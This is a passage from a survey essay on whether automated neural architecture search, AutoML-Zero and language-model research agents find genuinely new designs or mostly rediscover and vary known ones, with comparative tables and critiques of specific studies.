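
For the DARTS space, the 214 random designs give an estimate of the share. Their accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The published DARTS cell scored 97.24%, about 0.9 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random design in six is at least as good. The table compares this with figures from earlier sections.

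| What a random draw has to hit | Share of the space | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A DARTS design as good as the published one | about 1 in 6 | 2.6 |
| Swish, among single-block formulas | about 1 in 2,000 | 11 |
| The delta rule, in Chalmers's encoding | about 1 in 1.5 million | 20.5 |
| A program that learns linear regression | 1 in 10⁷ | 23 |
| A program that learns affine regression | 1 in 10¹² | 40 |

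The rows for Swish and the delta rule each count only one known result, so the share of good designs may be larger. The regression figures come from Real and colleagues' random-search experiments in AutoML-Zero, which used search spaces already limited to the necessary operations.

At AutoML-Zero's top speed of 10,000 programs per second on one processor core, random search would find a linear regression program in about 17 minutes on average. An affine regression program would take a little over three years. These times are short only because the programs are tiny. In Liu and colleagues' random baseline, each network took four GPU-hours to train on CIFAR-10. At that rate, if 1 in 10⁷ networks were a success, finding one would take about 4,600 GPU-years on average. Architecture searches therefore need either a narrow space or a much better method than random search.

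Evolution tries fewer programs than random search, but the size of the reduction varies greatly. On linear regression it needed 5.6 times fewer, which saves 2.5 of the 23 bits. On affine regression it needed 23,000 times fewer, which saves 14.5 of the 40. At the same speed, the affine search would take about 72 minutes instead of three years. A good search method can therefore make up for a wide search space when partial solutions already improve the score.

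Adding ops can use up such savings quickly. The run that found backpropagation allowed 3 ops in Predict and 8 in Learn, while the CIFAR-10 runs allowed 58 in each. Consider a program that needs one particular op on each of three lines in Predict and eight in Learn. With the longer lists, the chance of drawing all of them falls by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{58}{3}\right)^3 \times \left(\frac{58}{8}\right)^8 \approx 5.5 \times 10^{10},$$

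or about 36 bits. This overstates the loss, since the extra ops also allow other programs that work, but it gives an idea of the price of generality.

### AM and its programming language

Researchers had a similar debate decades earlier about AM, a program that Douglas Lenat presented in 1976. AM started with basic concepts from set theory and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth exploring, to modify the definitions of known concepts. Unlike most architecture searches, it also expanded the set of concepts it could build from, by adding its most interesting results.

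AM still ran out of good ideas. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat said this was because AM could not discover new heuristics. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase wrote that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) traced AM's early success to its programming language, Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program, and Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to such a program often produced another meaningful concept. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, applied similar changes to heuristics, and nearly all the results were useless. The space around AM's starting points contained many good mathematical concepts but few good heuristics.

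The same reasoning applies to AutoML-Zero. People developed machine learning in the language of vectors and matrices, so many of its standard algorithms are short in that language. The delta rule, for example, takes six lines. A list of operations from school mathematics therefore favors these algorithms, even though it looks neutral, because they are much easier to reach than an equally good method that would take 60 lines.

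The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of what caused its successes and failures. Architecture search did get such studies, with the random baselines and tests of training tricks appearing within three years of Zoph and Le's first paper.

### What wider spaces returned

Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, built a space that contains convolutional networks, Transformers and networks that are neither. A grammar generates each network by repeatedly expanding modules. A module can become:

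- two modules in a row
- parallel branches that merge again
- a module between two steps that rearrange the data
- a single op, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU.

Convolution is not on the list of operations, so a network can only perform it by cutting the image into patches, applying weights to each patch and putting the results back together. Attention likewise has to be built from branches, matrix multiplications and a softmax.

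People still shaped this space. Ericsson and colleagues set the chance that a module becomes a single operation at 0.32, because below about 0.31 random networks could grow without end. They also left out recurrent networks.

They tested the space on eight varied tasks, including recognising languages and predicting the results of chess games. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Space | Method | Average accuracy |
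|---|---|---|
| einspace | random sampling | 26.3% |
| einspace | random search | 59.8% |
| einspace | evolution from random networks | 74.7% |
| einspace | evolution from ResNet-18 | 78.2% |
| DARTS | random search | 80.4% |
| none | ResNet-18 without a search | 72.6% |

Good designs are clearly rarer in the wider space. When each method tried 1,000 networks, random search beat ResNet-18 on only one of the eight tasks, while evolution starting from random networks beat it on seven. So networks as good as ResNet-18 probably make up less than about a thousandth of einspace on most tasks, a rarity of at least 10 bits.

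The DARTS space has a higher average than einspace because of a single task, CIFARTile, in which each image consists of four CIFAR-10 photographs. Random search in the DARTS space scored 90.7% on that task, while evolution from ResNet-18 in einspace scored only 60.7%. On the other seven tasks, einspace averaged 80.7% and the DARTS space 78.9%. The assumptions built into the DARTS space thus help most on the kind of images people designed it for.

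Evolution starting from ResNet-18 improved on it in all eight tasks. A search that started from a mixture of human designs reached 97.9% on the language task, compared with 92.2% for ResNet-18. The search space was wide, but these gains depended on giving the search known designs to modify. Ericsson and colleagues report large changes to the starting networks, but their main experiments don't isolate which changes were responsible for the gains, so there is no clear candidate for a new mechanism.

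Jeong and colleagues compared random search in einspace with random search in the spaces their language model wrote. On CIFARTile, the error was 69.1% after 1,000 networks in einspace and 11.3% after 160 in the model's space. Part of this difference comes from the training settings, which the language model also chose. When they retrained their best CIFARTile network with einspace's settings, its error rose from 8.5% to 18.0%. This is still far below 69.1%, so most of the advantage probably comes from the space.

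The number of designs in a space is a poor guide to their variety. *Towards Discovering Neural Architectures from Scratch* describes how to define spaces hundreds of orders of magnitude larger than the usual ones. But according to Ericsson and colleagues, later work by the same group was still limited to convolutional networks. Evolutionary search in one of that group's spaces averaged 63.7% on the eight tasks, 11 points less than in einspace.

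In *Universal Neural Architecture Space*, Týbl and Neumann (2025) wrote that architecture search had not yet produced a novel network that meaningfully outperformed popular human designs. Their space, UniNAS, offers 27 operations and allows almost any arrangement of them within a block, as long as the dimensions match. Every block in a network can be different, but people fixed the outer layout of four stages. The search scored networks with a zero-cost proxy instead of training them, and took 12 hours on one GPU.

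The resulting network, UniNAS-A, scored 81.15% on ImageNet. Týbl and Neumann trained human designs of similar size in the same way, and the best of them, a Vision Transformer, scored 80.64%. UniNAS-A had a clearer lead at dividing scenes into labelled regions, scoring 45.6 against 42.4 for CoAtNet, a human design that mixes convolutions and attention.

According to Týbl and Neumann, UniNAS-A resembles two attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run in parallel) with some operations added and others removed. The search space made such a variant likely, because two of its 27 operations are the matrix products that attention needs, and one of these includes the scaling factor that Transformers use. The choice of proxy also affected the score by more than UniNAS-A's lead over the Vision Transformer. With three other zero-cost proxies, the search returned networks that scored 80.39%,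 80.48% and 80.85%, and two of these scored lower than the Vision Transformer.

### Other explanations for rediscovery

The search space is enough to explain why searches over cells produce familiar-looking results. It explains less about AutoML-Zero's CIFAR-10 runs, where the designers had built in some knowledge but not gradient descent or weight averaging.

Searches may rediscover known techniques because those techniques are the best ones. If so, searches in very different spaces should find the same techniques. This has happened for simple learning rules, where Chalmers's search and AutoML-Zero both arrived at gradient descent for linear models. It is hard to think of a better rule for these models that is equally short. The explanation is weaker for larger designs. People later developed the Vision Transformer and the optimiser Muon, so the networks and optimisers that earlier searches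 had found were not the best possible.

The proxy tasks may also favour known techniques. In AutoML-Zero, for example, a decaying learning rate evolved far more often when training was short. Short training can also lead a search to choose a weaker design. Li and Talwalkar trained four DARTS designs for 100 epochs and then for 600, and the best design after 100 epochs was the worst after 600.

Testing small networks may do less harm than it seems. Yang and colleagues ranked 32 random designs with 8 cells and again with 20, and the two rankings agreed on the order of about 77% of pairs. Repeating the training at the same depth gave only 74% agreement, so ordinary training noise could explain most of the disagreement, though they attribute it to depth.

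A more general bias comes from the benchmarks. People developed many of the known techniques on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Penn Treebank, and most searches then optimised for the same three, so they probably often arrived at the same techniques. This bias would also fit Ericsson and colleagues' observation that their searches did especially well on tasks far from ordinary image recognition, although a wider search space could produce the same pattern.

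Finally, researchers may notice only what they recognise, which would inflate the share of rediscoveries. In the best CIFAR-10 program from AutoML-Zero, the tested sections without a known technique made no significant difference to accuracy. This suggests that Real and colleagues didn't overlook a major new technique in that program, but it is only one of 20 winning programs, and people chose which sections to test. Testing every recurring piece of code in all 20 programs by removing it, including pieces that look like clutter, would give a fairer count of what evolution found.

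## Do research agents built on language models go beyond known designs?

Research agents have improved many networks, but in the studies from 2025 and 2026 described here, almost all of their designs combine previously published ideas. A narrow search space can't explain this, because an agent writes ordinary code and can in principle return any network that runs on the available hardware, including one built from operations nobody has named.

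Research agents are limited by what their language models are likely to write. These models learn to write code from papers and repositories in which some designs appear thousands of times and most possible designs never appear. This makes known techniques very easy to produce, but it doesn't help in the same way with designs that have no precedent. In AutoML-Zero's restricted test, random sampling found a program for linear regression about once in ten million attempts, while a current language model can write one at the first request.

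Training on the literature also makes rediscoveries harder to interpret, because an agent that arrives at a published technique may just be repeating something from its training data. AutoML-Zero's programs, by contrast, contained no record of gradient descent, so evolution had to find it.

### Where the ideas in ASI-Arch came from

ASI-Arch is a system for designing linear attention, the cheaper, fixed-memory form of attention that Jet-Nemotron also uses. The paper on it appeared in July 2025 under the title *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and has since become Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The main search used two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, in a loop:

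1. A model reads the code of one of the ten best designs so far, summaries of a few others, and notes that the researchers had distilled from about 100 papers on linear attention. It then writes a new layer and explains the reason for it.
2. Other checks reject proposals that are too similar to earlier ones or contain obvious errors.
3. The system trains a small network with the new layer and tests it.
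4. A model analyses the result and stores its conclusions for later rounds.

People still fixed much of the design. Every proposal had to replace one layer of DeltaNet, a human-designed network, while keeping the layer's inputs, outputs and width. The layer's computation had to grow more slowly with sequence length than that of full attention. The model could redesign the inside of the layer but not the rest of the network, much like the searches that designed a cell for a fixed stack.

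The score for each design was

$$\text{fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big]$$

The first two terms measure improvement over DeltaNet, and $\sigma$ flattens large values so that neither term can dominate. The third is a score from a language model that considers novelty, efficiency and elegance. The system also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network was using the later words it was supposed to predict. That assumption is usually right, but the rule would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

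The search tried 1,773 designs, of which 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art in their own tests at that size. They trained the five most promising with 1.3 billion weights. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The best of the five designs averaged 52.0% on 14 tests, compared with 51.0% for DeltaNet and 51.4% for Mamba2, the best human design in the comparison. Xu and colleagues describe its gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, which is correct (0.97 points against 0.34) but makes a small difference sound large. On average, the five designs beat DeltaNet by 0.56 points. Rankings at such small margins also aren't stable. Gated DeltaNet, a human improvement on DeltaNet, beat DeltaNet at 340 million weights but lost to it at 1.3 billion.

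Perplexity gives better evidence of an improvement. All five designs predicted Wikipedia text better than DeltaNet, with perplexities of 15.8 to 16.7 against 17.0. But they also trained 18% to 32% more slowly and used 42% to 99% more memory. Every network was trained on the same amount of text, not for the same amount of computing time, so part of the new designs' advantage may come from extra computation.

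The designs are variants of known ones. The five best all send the signal along several parallel paths, such as a short-range convolution and DeltaNet's original update, and mix the results using learned gates. Both ideas are familiar from human designs, parallel paths from Inception and learned gates from the LSTM. The 105 designs also overlap a lot. More than a dozen have names that begin with "FusionGate", and some share both a name and most of their structure.

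Xu and colleagues tried to measure where the ideas came from. They asked a language model to assign each component of each design to one of three sources:

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from human papers | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Analysis of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model's own ideas | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Even the last row probably overstates novelty. It counts ideas that came from neither the supplied notes nor the experiments, but the model could have learned them from other papers during its training. The model's own ideas were also less common among the best designs than among the rest. Xu and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they think a system in such a specialised field should build on existing knowledge. That is reasonable if the aim is a better network rather than a new idea.

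They also had the system turn its results into general design rules and apply them to three other human-designed networks. The average score rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. GLA started about two points behind the other two and ended level with their starting scores, so the rules may mainly have given GLA something the others already had.

### Rediscovery or memory?

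In a longer study of a single agent, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) report several "independent rediscoveries". They let one model work for about ten weeks on an unusual kind of vision Transformer. The agent ran about 100 experiments, one at a time, using around 2,400 GPU-hours. They describe the model only as a frontier language model.

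A normal Vision Transformer uses attention to compare patches of an image. The one in Safdar and Saadeldin's study could only compare feature maps, each of which records where one pattern occurs across the whole image. They chose this problem because most published advice concerns normal Vision Transformers, so the agent couldn't simply rely on that advice.

The largest gain still came from a standard component. In its first experiment, the agent added feed-forward layers to the attention blocks, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.7% to 91.1%. This was about 80% of its total improvement on the dataset. Ordinary Transformers have these layers, and the agent's starting code already had a setting to turn them on.

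The table lists the findings that Safdar and Saadeldin count as rediscoveries, with the differences in accuracy behind them.

| Finding | Published counterpart they cite | Evidence, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Several attention heads work worse than one | XCiT (2021) | 1.13 and 0.36 lost with more heads |
| Feed-forward layers are essential | Universal Transformer | 1.07 lost in a deep network without them |
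| Deep networks beat wide ones | EfficientNet (2019) | for example, 0.10 lost with wider but fewer blocks |
| 5 × 5 filters are the best size | ConvNeXt (2022) | 0.16 better than 3 × 3, 0.26 better than 7 × 7 |
| Randomly skipping layers hurts a network that underfits | standard practice | 0.46 gained by stopping it |
| RMSNorm and LayerNorm are not interchangeable | none; most work treats them as equivalent | 0.23 lost with RMSNorm |

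The agent probably did not reach these results independently. It had no access to papers during the first 42 experiments, but its language model was trained on web text that very likely covered EfficientNet and the standard advice about feed-forward layers. Safdar and Saadeldin raise this possibility and leave it open. Their experiments can show that a finding held in this network, but not that the agent thought of testing it without help from its training data.

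Some of the findings may not hold. Two training runs of the same DARTS design differed by 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 on average, and several results in the table come from single runs and are not much larger than that. XCiT, the first counterpart, is also a poor match for the agent's preference for one head. It compares feature maps, but it divides them among several heads, which its designers found helpful. The agent's preference may still be a useful result for this network.

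AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, is a better test of whether the model relies on memory because the subject was hidden in seven of its 17 tasks. For those seven, the model was given only the data, the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the scoring rule and a placeholder name. It identified the subject of just one, predicting the results of chess games. Its networks still had an average error of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best of six conventional searches on each task.

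When it did know the task, recall seems to have mattered more. For Darcy Flow, the fluid problem from the previous section, three different Claude models all began with a Fourier neural operator, a network people had designed for such equations. AgentNAS beat all published results on eight of the ten named tasks but only three of the seven unnamed ones. Memory may not explain the difference, since the unnamed tasks had stronger competition. Together, the results suggest that a model can go beyond looking up an answer and adapt known parts to an unfamiliar problem, though this falls short of inventing a new part.

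### Do agents search architectures or tune settings?

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents with full access to the code do more than make small adjustments, such as changing the learning rate. The argument is based on 10,469 experiments in recognising collisions in dashboard camera videos, which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed in 27 days.

Li's main evidence is that architecture explained 94% of the variance in performance. The figure comes from grouping experiments by architecture and calculating

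$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the groups' averages}}{\text{total variation}}$$

Suppose architecture A scores 0.90 and 0.92 with two different learning rates, and architecture B scores 0.50 and 0.52. The overall average is 0.71. The squared distances from it add up to 0.1604, and the difference between the two architectures accounts for 0.16 of that, so $\eta^2$ is 99.8%. It would be the same if someone had picked these four experiments at random. A high $\eta^2$ shows that the choice of architecture matters in the space, but it does not show how the agent searched that space.

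Li's own follow-up on a second set of collision videos illustrates the problem. Architecture explained 75% of the variance in 31 experiments, all chosen by a random procedure.

The 94% also depends on the group sizes. It comes from 838 experiments, and it fell to 50% when Li took ten from each group to balance them. Nearly all of the effect comes from the decision whether to use V-JEPA 2, a network already trained on video. Among experiments that used it, the choice of the next component explained only 3.5%. The agents, which spent the first ten days trying image networks, had therefore mainly learned that a video network works better on videos.

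People had also listed the architectures in advance. The list had 6 pretrained networks, 5 ways to process the sequence of frames and 4 ways to summarise it, which makes 120 combinations. The agents went beyond this list at least once, when they joined the outputs of three pretrained networks. This is a common technique, and the best design that used it ranked tenth.

The software also had serious faults. It tested 8,730 experiments on the wrong data. For most of the project, it ignored the agents' choice of loss function and always summarised the frames in the same way, so the agents were choosing between options that had no effect. People had to find these errors. Li appears to have a stake in the software, Orze, because the paper's contact address contains its name.

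After the last repair, the agents' first 50 experiments reached a score of 0.985, while 50 random configurations reached 0.965. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could learn from more than 7,000 earlier experiments and had already settled on V-JEPA 2.

Jeong and colleagues ran a fairer test. They took the first network that Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed for each of six tasks and gave the model 160 attempts to improve it by adjusting only the training settings. They compared this with 160 attempts in which it could also change the architecture. On CIFARTile, the task with four photographs per image, the first network had an error of 69.6%. Tuning alone reduced it to 57.2%, and changing the architecture as well reduced it to 11.2%. The wider search also did much better on four of the other five tasks. Agents can therefore find a much better architecture than their first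 attempt, at least on small and unusual tasks.

Research agents have less room to improve on a well-tuned starting point. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for improving the code that trains a small language model in Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch project. Some methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the depth of the network and several learning rates, while others let a language model rewrite the training code freely. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time, divided into five-minute training runs, and three attempts. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

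| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | nothing | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro editing code | training code | 0.9826 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | training code | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | training code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
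| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE uses statistics from earlier attempts to estimate which settings are promising, without using any knowledge of neural networks. Claude Opus 4.6 only matched it, although the agent could change the code in any way. The difference between their results is far smaller than the variation between repeated attempts. If the agent had found an important new mechanism in the code, it should have done better than TPE. However, five minutes of training may be too short for some mechanisms to help, and people had already chosen sensible ranges for the 14 settings.

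Language models did worst when they had to choose the settings directly. Qwen3.5-27B kept proposing nearly the same values and finished behind random search. The same model did much better when it could edit the code, so most of the code-editing agent's advantage over the settings-only version must come from that freedom.

### Why agents make small changes

Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also started with small adjustments, changing the code in only 2 of its first 42 experiments (5%) and settings in the rest. After the researchers gave it access to published papers, 16 of its next 21 experiments (76%) involved new code, and the agent cited more than 24 papers.

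The papers alone may not explain the jump, because the researchers also authorised code changes and told the agent to look for new mechanisms at the same time, and either could have caused it. Successful changes gained an average of 0.19 points with the new code, compared with 0.29 before (leaving out the very large first gain). Safdar and Saadeldin write that the agent selected and adapted published ideas and did not invent them.

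In the last phase, on ImageNet, the researchers asked the agent for bold changes to the network's structure and suggested five directions. The agent tried all five, but only two of its 18 experiments improved the network, raising its accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Most of the gain came from a block based on Linformer, a human design from 2020, and the block also made the network 20% larger. The agent then tried five small modifications of the block, and all of them failed. It wrote in its notes that it needed to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another small change.

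Safdar and Saadeldin blame this behaviour mostly on their own rules. The agent had to change one thing at a time, keep the change if accuracy improved and undo it otherwise. This is hill climbing, which can't find two changes that help only in combination. Suppose one change alone lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and another lowers it by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.5. The agent would reject each change in turn and never try them together. Regularised evolution can keep a slightly worse design in its population long enough to try the second change.

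Some of the agent's caution seems to come from the model. After a bold idea failed, the agent made several safe proposals in a row, even when the rules allowed another risky one. It also kept returning to well-known papers. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't vary the rules, so their view of which caution comes from the model and which from the rules is a judgement based on one run.

A controlled experiment supports the view that the set-up matters, but points to a different part of it, the agents' record of past attempts. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* that agents become more cautious as this record grows. Agents using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash began a programming contest by changing about 100 lines at a time, but a single agent was soon changing only a few.

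Tan and colleagues then took agents that had stopped making progress and either let them continue or restarted them with an empty history and only the best solution so far.

| Agents | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Four agents sharing solutions | 1.4% | 9.2% |

Restarting also cost about half as much, because the model no longer had to reread a long history. The restarted agents still built on a single best solution, so this can't be the only reason agents get stuck, and the accumulated history also contributes.

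The effect also appeared on Karpathy's training code. With the same total budget, one agent and four separate agents both reached 0.980 bits per byte on average, while a team that restarted three times reached 0.961. This looks much better than the scores in Ferreira and colleagues' study, but a model gets further in five minutes of training on faster hardware, so the results may not be comparable. Tan and colleagues measured the scores and the size of the changes, but not novelty. A larger edit has more room for a new idea, but it could equally be a larger piece of familiar code.

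### Combining an agent with a classical search

Some of the best results came from giving the language model only part of the work. AgentNAS does this in three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposes up to 160 networks, learning from the results as it goes, and the best becomes the starting point.
2. The model divides this network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
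3. Regularised evolution tries up to 160 combinations of the alternatives.

If all 20 slots were full, there would be 8²⁰ (about 10¹⁸) combinations, roughly as many as in the DARTS space, but nobody would have to design them by hand.

AgentNAS beat the published results on 11 of 17 tasks, and its first stage alone did so on 10. Most of its advantage over earlier methods therefore came from the model's own proposals. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The evolutionary stage produced a statistically significant improvement on three of them, including CIFARTile, where it reduced the average error from 10.3% to 9.1%. On the other three, the average error rose slightly.

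A language model's proposals tend to stop improving after a while, and on several tasks, switching to evolution then worked better than asking for more proposals. Evolution can test combinations systematically, whereas the model starts afresh with each network. Random search did about as well as evolution in the same search spaces. GDAS, a relative of DARTS, did much worse on two of the six tasks, though Jeong and colleagues ran it with untuned settings.

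Evolution made familiar changes. For the chess task, it added gates to networks that had none, and for CIFARTile it added squeeze-and-excitation and similar blocks. It had little chance of finding anything stranger, because the language model had written all the alternatives. In earlier searches, human designers did this job, filling the search space with parts they knew to work.

Centaur, the best method in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, combines a language model with a classical search method called CMA-ES. CMA-ES tracks which settings are promising and how they depend on each other. In 30% of attempts, the language model receives this information and may propose different settings. With Claude Opus 4.6, Centaur scored 0.9739, compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone (lower is better). With a model of only 0.8 billion weights, it scored 0.9766. The language model's knowledge of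 training networks helped, but Centaur could adjust only the 14 settings, so it could not produce a new mechanism.

### One unfamiliar design in 72

None of these studies had an outside reviewer compare each design with the literature. The closest thing to that comes from computer hardware. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ArchEval v0.5*, gave four agents 20 design problems, six of which required them to write the code for a mechanism, such as a rule for managing memory. Each agent attempted those six problems at three levels of support, for 72 submissions in total. A design counted as novel if it did more than combine and tune up to three known methods.

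The only submission to meet this standard came from GPT-5.5, working in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. It was a rule for choosing what to discard from a cache, a small, fast memory, when it is full. The standard rule discards whatever the processor has gone longest without using, because recently used data is likely to be needed again. GPT-5.5's rule scrambled several memory addresses into a number and used that number to choose what to discard, with two further adjustments. The processor ran 9% slower than with the standard rule.

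Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to choosing which data to discard practically at random, which ignores information about recent use. But random discarding is an old method that some processors use. By the definitions used here, the design is probably a variant, which would leave no new mechanism among the 72.

The count has weaknesses. The language model that judged novelty, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the four agents tested. Each agent attempted each problem only once per level of support. Hardware design is a different field with its own literature, so the rate may not apply to neural networks.

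The experiment suggests that agents might avoid new ideas partly because it is hard to predict how well they will work. Published results give some idea of how a known method will perform, but judging an unfamiliar one requires either good judgement or a test. GPT-5.5 produced its unusual rule when it had to submit a design without testing it in a simulator, and in that setting it overestimated the performance of its own designs in 65% of cases. Yet being able to test was not enough to produce new ideas, since none of the 48 submissions made with access to a simulator contained a novel design.

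### Stronger models and Discovery Loop

The most capable public models of December 2026 are newer than any model named in these studies. That matters because stronger models did better at the most open-ended work. When editing Karpathy's training code, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights reached a score of 0.9910 (lower is better), its 27-billion-weight version 0.9814 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.9770. Size did not fully determine the results, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse than the larger Qwen model. In AgentNAS, every model tested could propose a good starting network, but two of the weaker ones sometimes failed to write a usable search space around it.

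Better scores don't necessarily mean newer ideas. Only the hardware study counted novel designs, so the others give no trend in novelty to extrapolate. We can't safely assume that current models have the same limits, especially as AI systems have since produced new results in mathematics.

In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le founded Discovery Loop. The company plans to automate machine learning research first and use the results to improve its own technology. Le co-wrote the 2016 paper that popularized architecture search and the AutoML-Zero paper, and the company lists neural architecture search among its founders' past achievements.

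Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a founding team of 43. According to Dean, its agents had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops" on its models, infrastructure and other problems. Dean also wrote that the team had at least ten times the productivity per person that its members had seen elsewhere, but did not say how this was measured. The announcement describes no specific design or test result that could be compared with earlier human work.

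## What does this record say about automated AI research in general?

Discovery Loop is betting that automated research will achieve more than earlier automated searches did. The history of those searches points to a more modest forecast. They mostly refined known designs, so automated AI research will refine the current approach, large Transformers trained by gradient descent, and won't replace it. That conclusion needs four claims:

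- Past searches mostly returned rediscoveries and variants.
- Future automated research will be similar in whatever respect caused this.
- Variants bring only modest improvements.
- People are better at finding replacements.

The searches are good evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the rest.

### Are past searches a good guide?

Neural architecture search and AutoML-Zero are unusually relevant to automated AI research because the programs did machine learning research, and anyone can compare their results with the earlier literature. Nearly every search returned a rediscovery or a variant of a known idea, even though the search methods were very different, ranging from evolution to gradient descent. Research agents built on language models have also mostly combined published ideas.

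The classical searches lacked abilities that researchers rely on. The program that found NASNet couldn't read a paper, work out why a cell performed well, or add attention to its own list of operations. A research agent can do all of these. The classical searches also judged designs on small proxy tasks, and a company with enough compute could follow those with larger tests.

They also had a different aim. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes most AutoML research, which fits human-designed solutions to new data, from the discovery of new algorithms. Architecture searches were judged on accuracy, not novelty, so finding a known technique that scored well was a complete success.

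Goldie and colleagues see a similar problem in current tests of research agents. Many of these tests start from complete working code, and in one of them the agents fell back on tuning settings. Their system, DiscoGen, generates tasks in which a component such as the loss function can start empty. It also keeps some datasets hidden until the agent has finished, to test whether an algorithm works on problems it wasn't developed for. If agents invent more when they start from an empty component, the starting code accounts for part of their tendency to tune settings.

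### How often do human changes help?

Most human-designed modifications also fail when tested systematically. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) put variants of the Transformer into one code base and trained them all with the same settings, keeping the number of weights or operations roughly constant where they could. Only 15 of the 51 variants in their results had a lower final loss than the plain Transformer, and several of those 15 had more weights or ran more slowly.

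The table shows some of the human designs alongside two products of automated search. Lower is better.

| Variant | Origin | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer (five times as many weights) | people | 1.758 |
| SwiGLU | people, who added a gate to Swish | 1.789 |
| Plain Transformer | people | 1.838 |
| GELU | people | 1.838 |
| Swish | search | 1.847 |
| Evolved Transformer | search | 1.863 |
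| Universal Transformer | people | 2.053 |

Neither of the two designs found by search beat the plain Transformer, and most of the human designs didn't either. Even on translation, the task So and colleagues had used in their search, the Evolved Transformer only tied it, scoring 26.58 BLEU against 26.62. Two designs are too few to compare the success rates of automated search and human researchers.

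Narang and colleagues considered whether their own work was at fault. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265. The plain Transformer had reached 2.182 by that point. Their preferred explanation is that many improvements depend on details of the code and task where people first found them.

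Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached much the same result in a newer study, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights with 19 modifications, nearly all of them newer, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. By a loose standard, six modifications helped, six hurt and seven made no clear difference. Testing 19 ideas makes a few lucky results likely, so they then applied a stricter standard. Two modifications passed, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion weights.

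The other, Softpick, changes how attention turns scores into weights. Even this result is uncertain, because the strict test estimates noise from only three baseline runs. Comparing three runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 after correcting for 19 tests.

Squared ReLU, which came from the Primer search, was among the six that passed the loose standard. It averaged 48.8%, compared with 48.3% for the baseline, and ranked fifth of the 19. Zhao and colleagues chose the modifications by hand, so the ranking isn't a fair comparison between programs and people, but it does show that a variant found by search can be competitive with ones designed by people.

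Machine learning research normally produces mostly refinements, many of which don't last. The case that people do better than automated searches rests on a few big successes, such as the Transformer, but people have made far more attempts. Suppose one project in 1,000 leads to a replacement for the standard approach, whether it is a human project or an automated search. A hundred searches would then find no replacement about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). I don't have a measured rate, but researchers publish tens of thousands of machine learning papers a year and very few replace a standard design.

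### How much came from a few large changes?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of a much larger gain. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They trained small LSTMs and Transformers and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. They then extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023:

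| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All smaller changes they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
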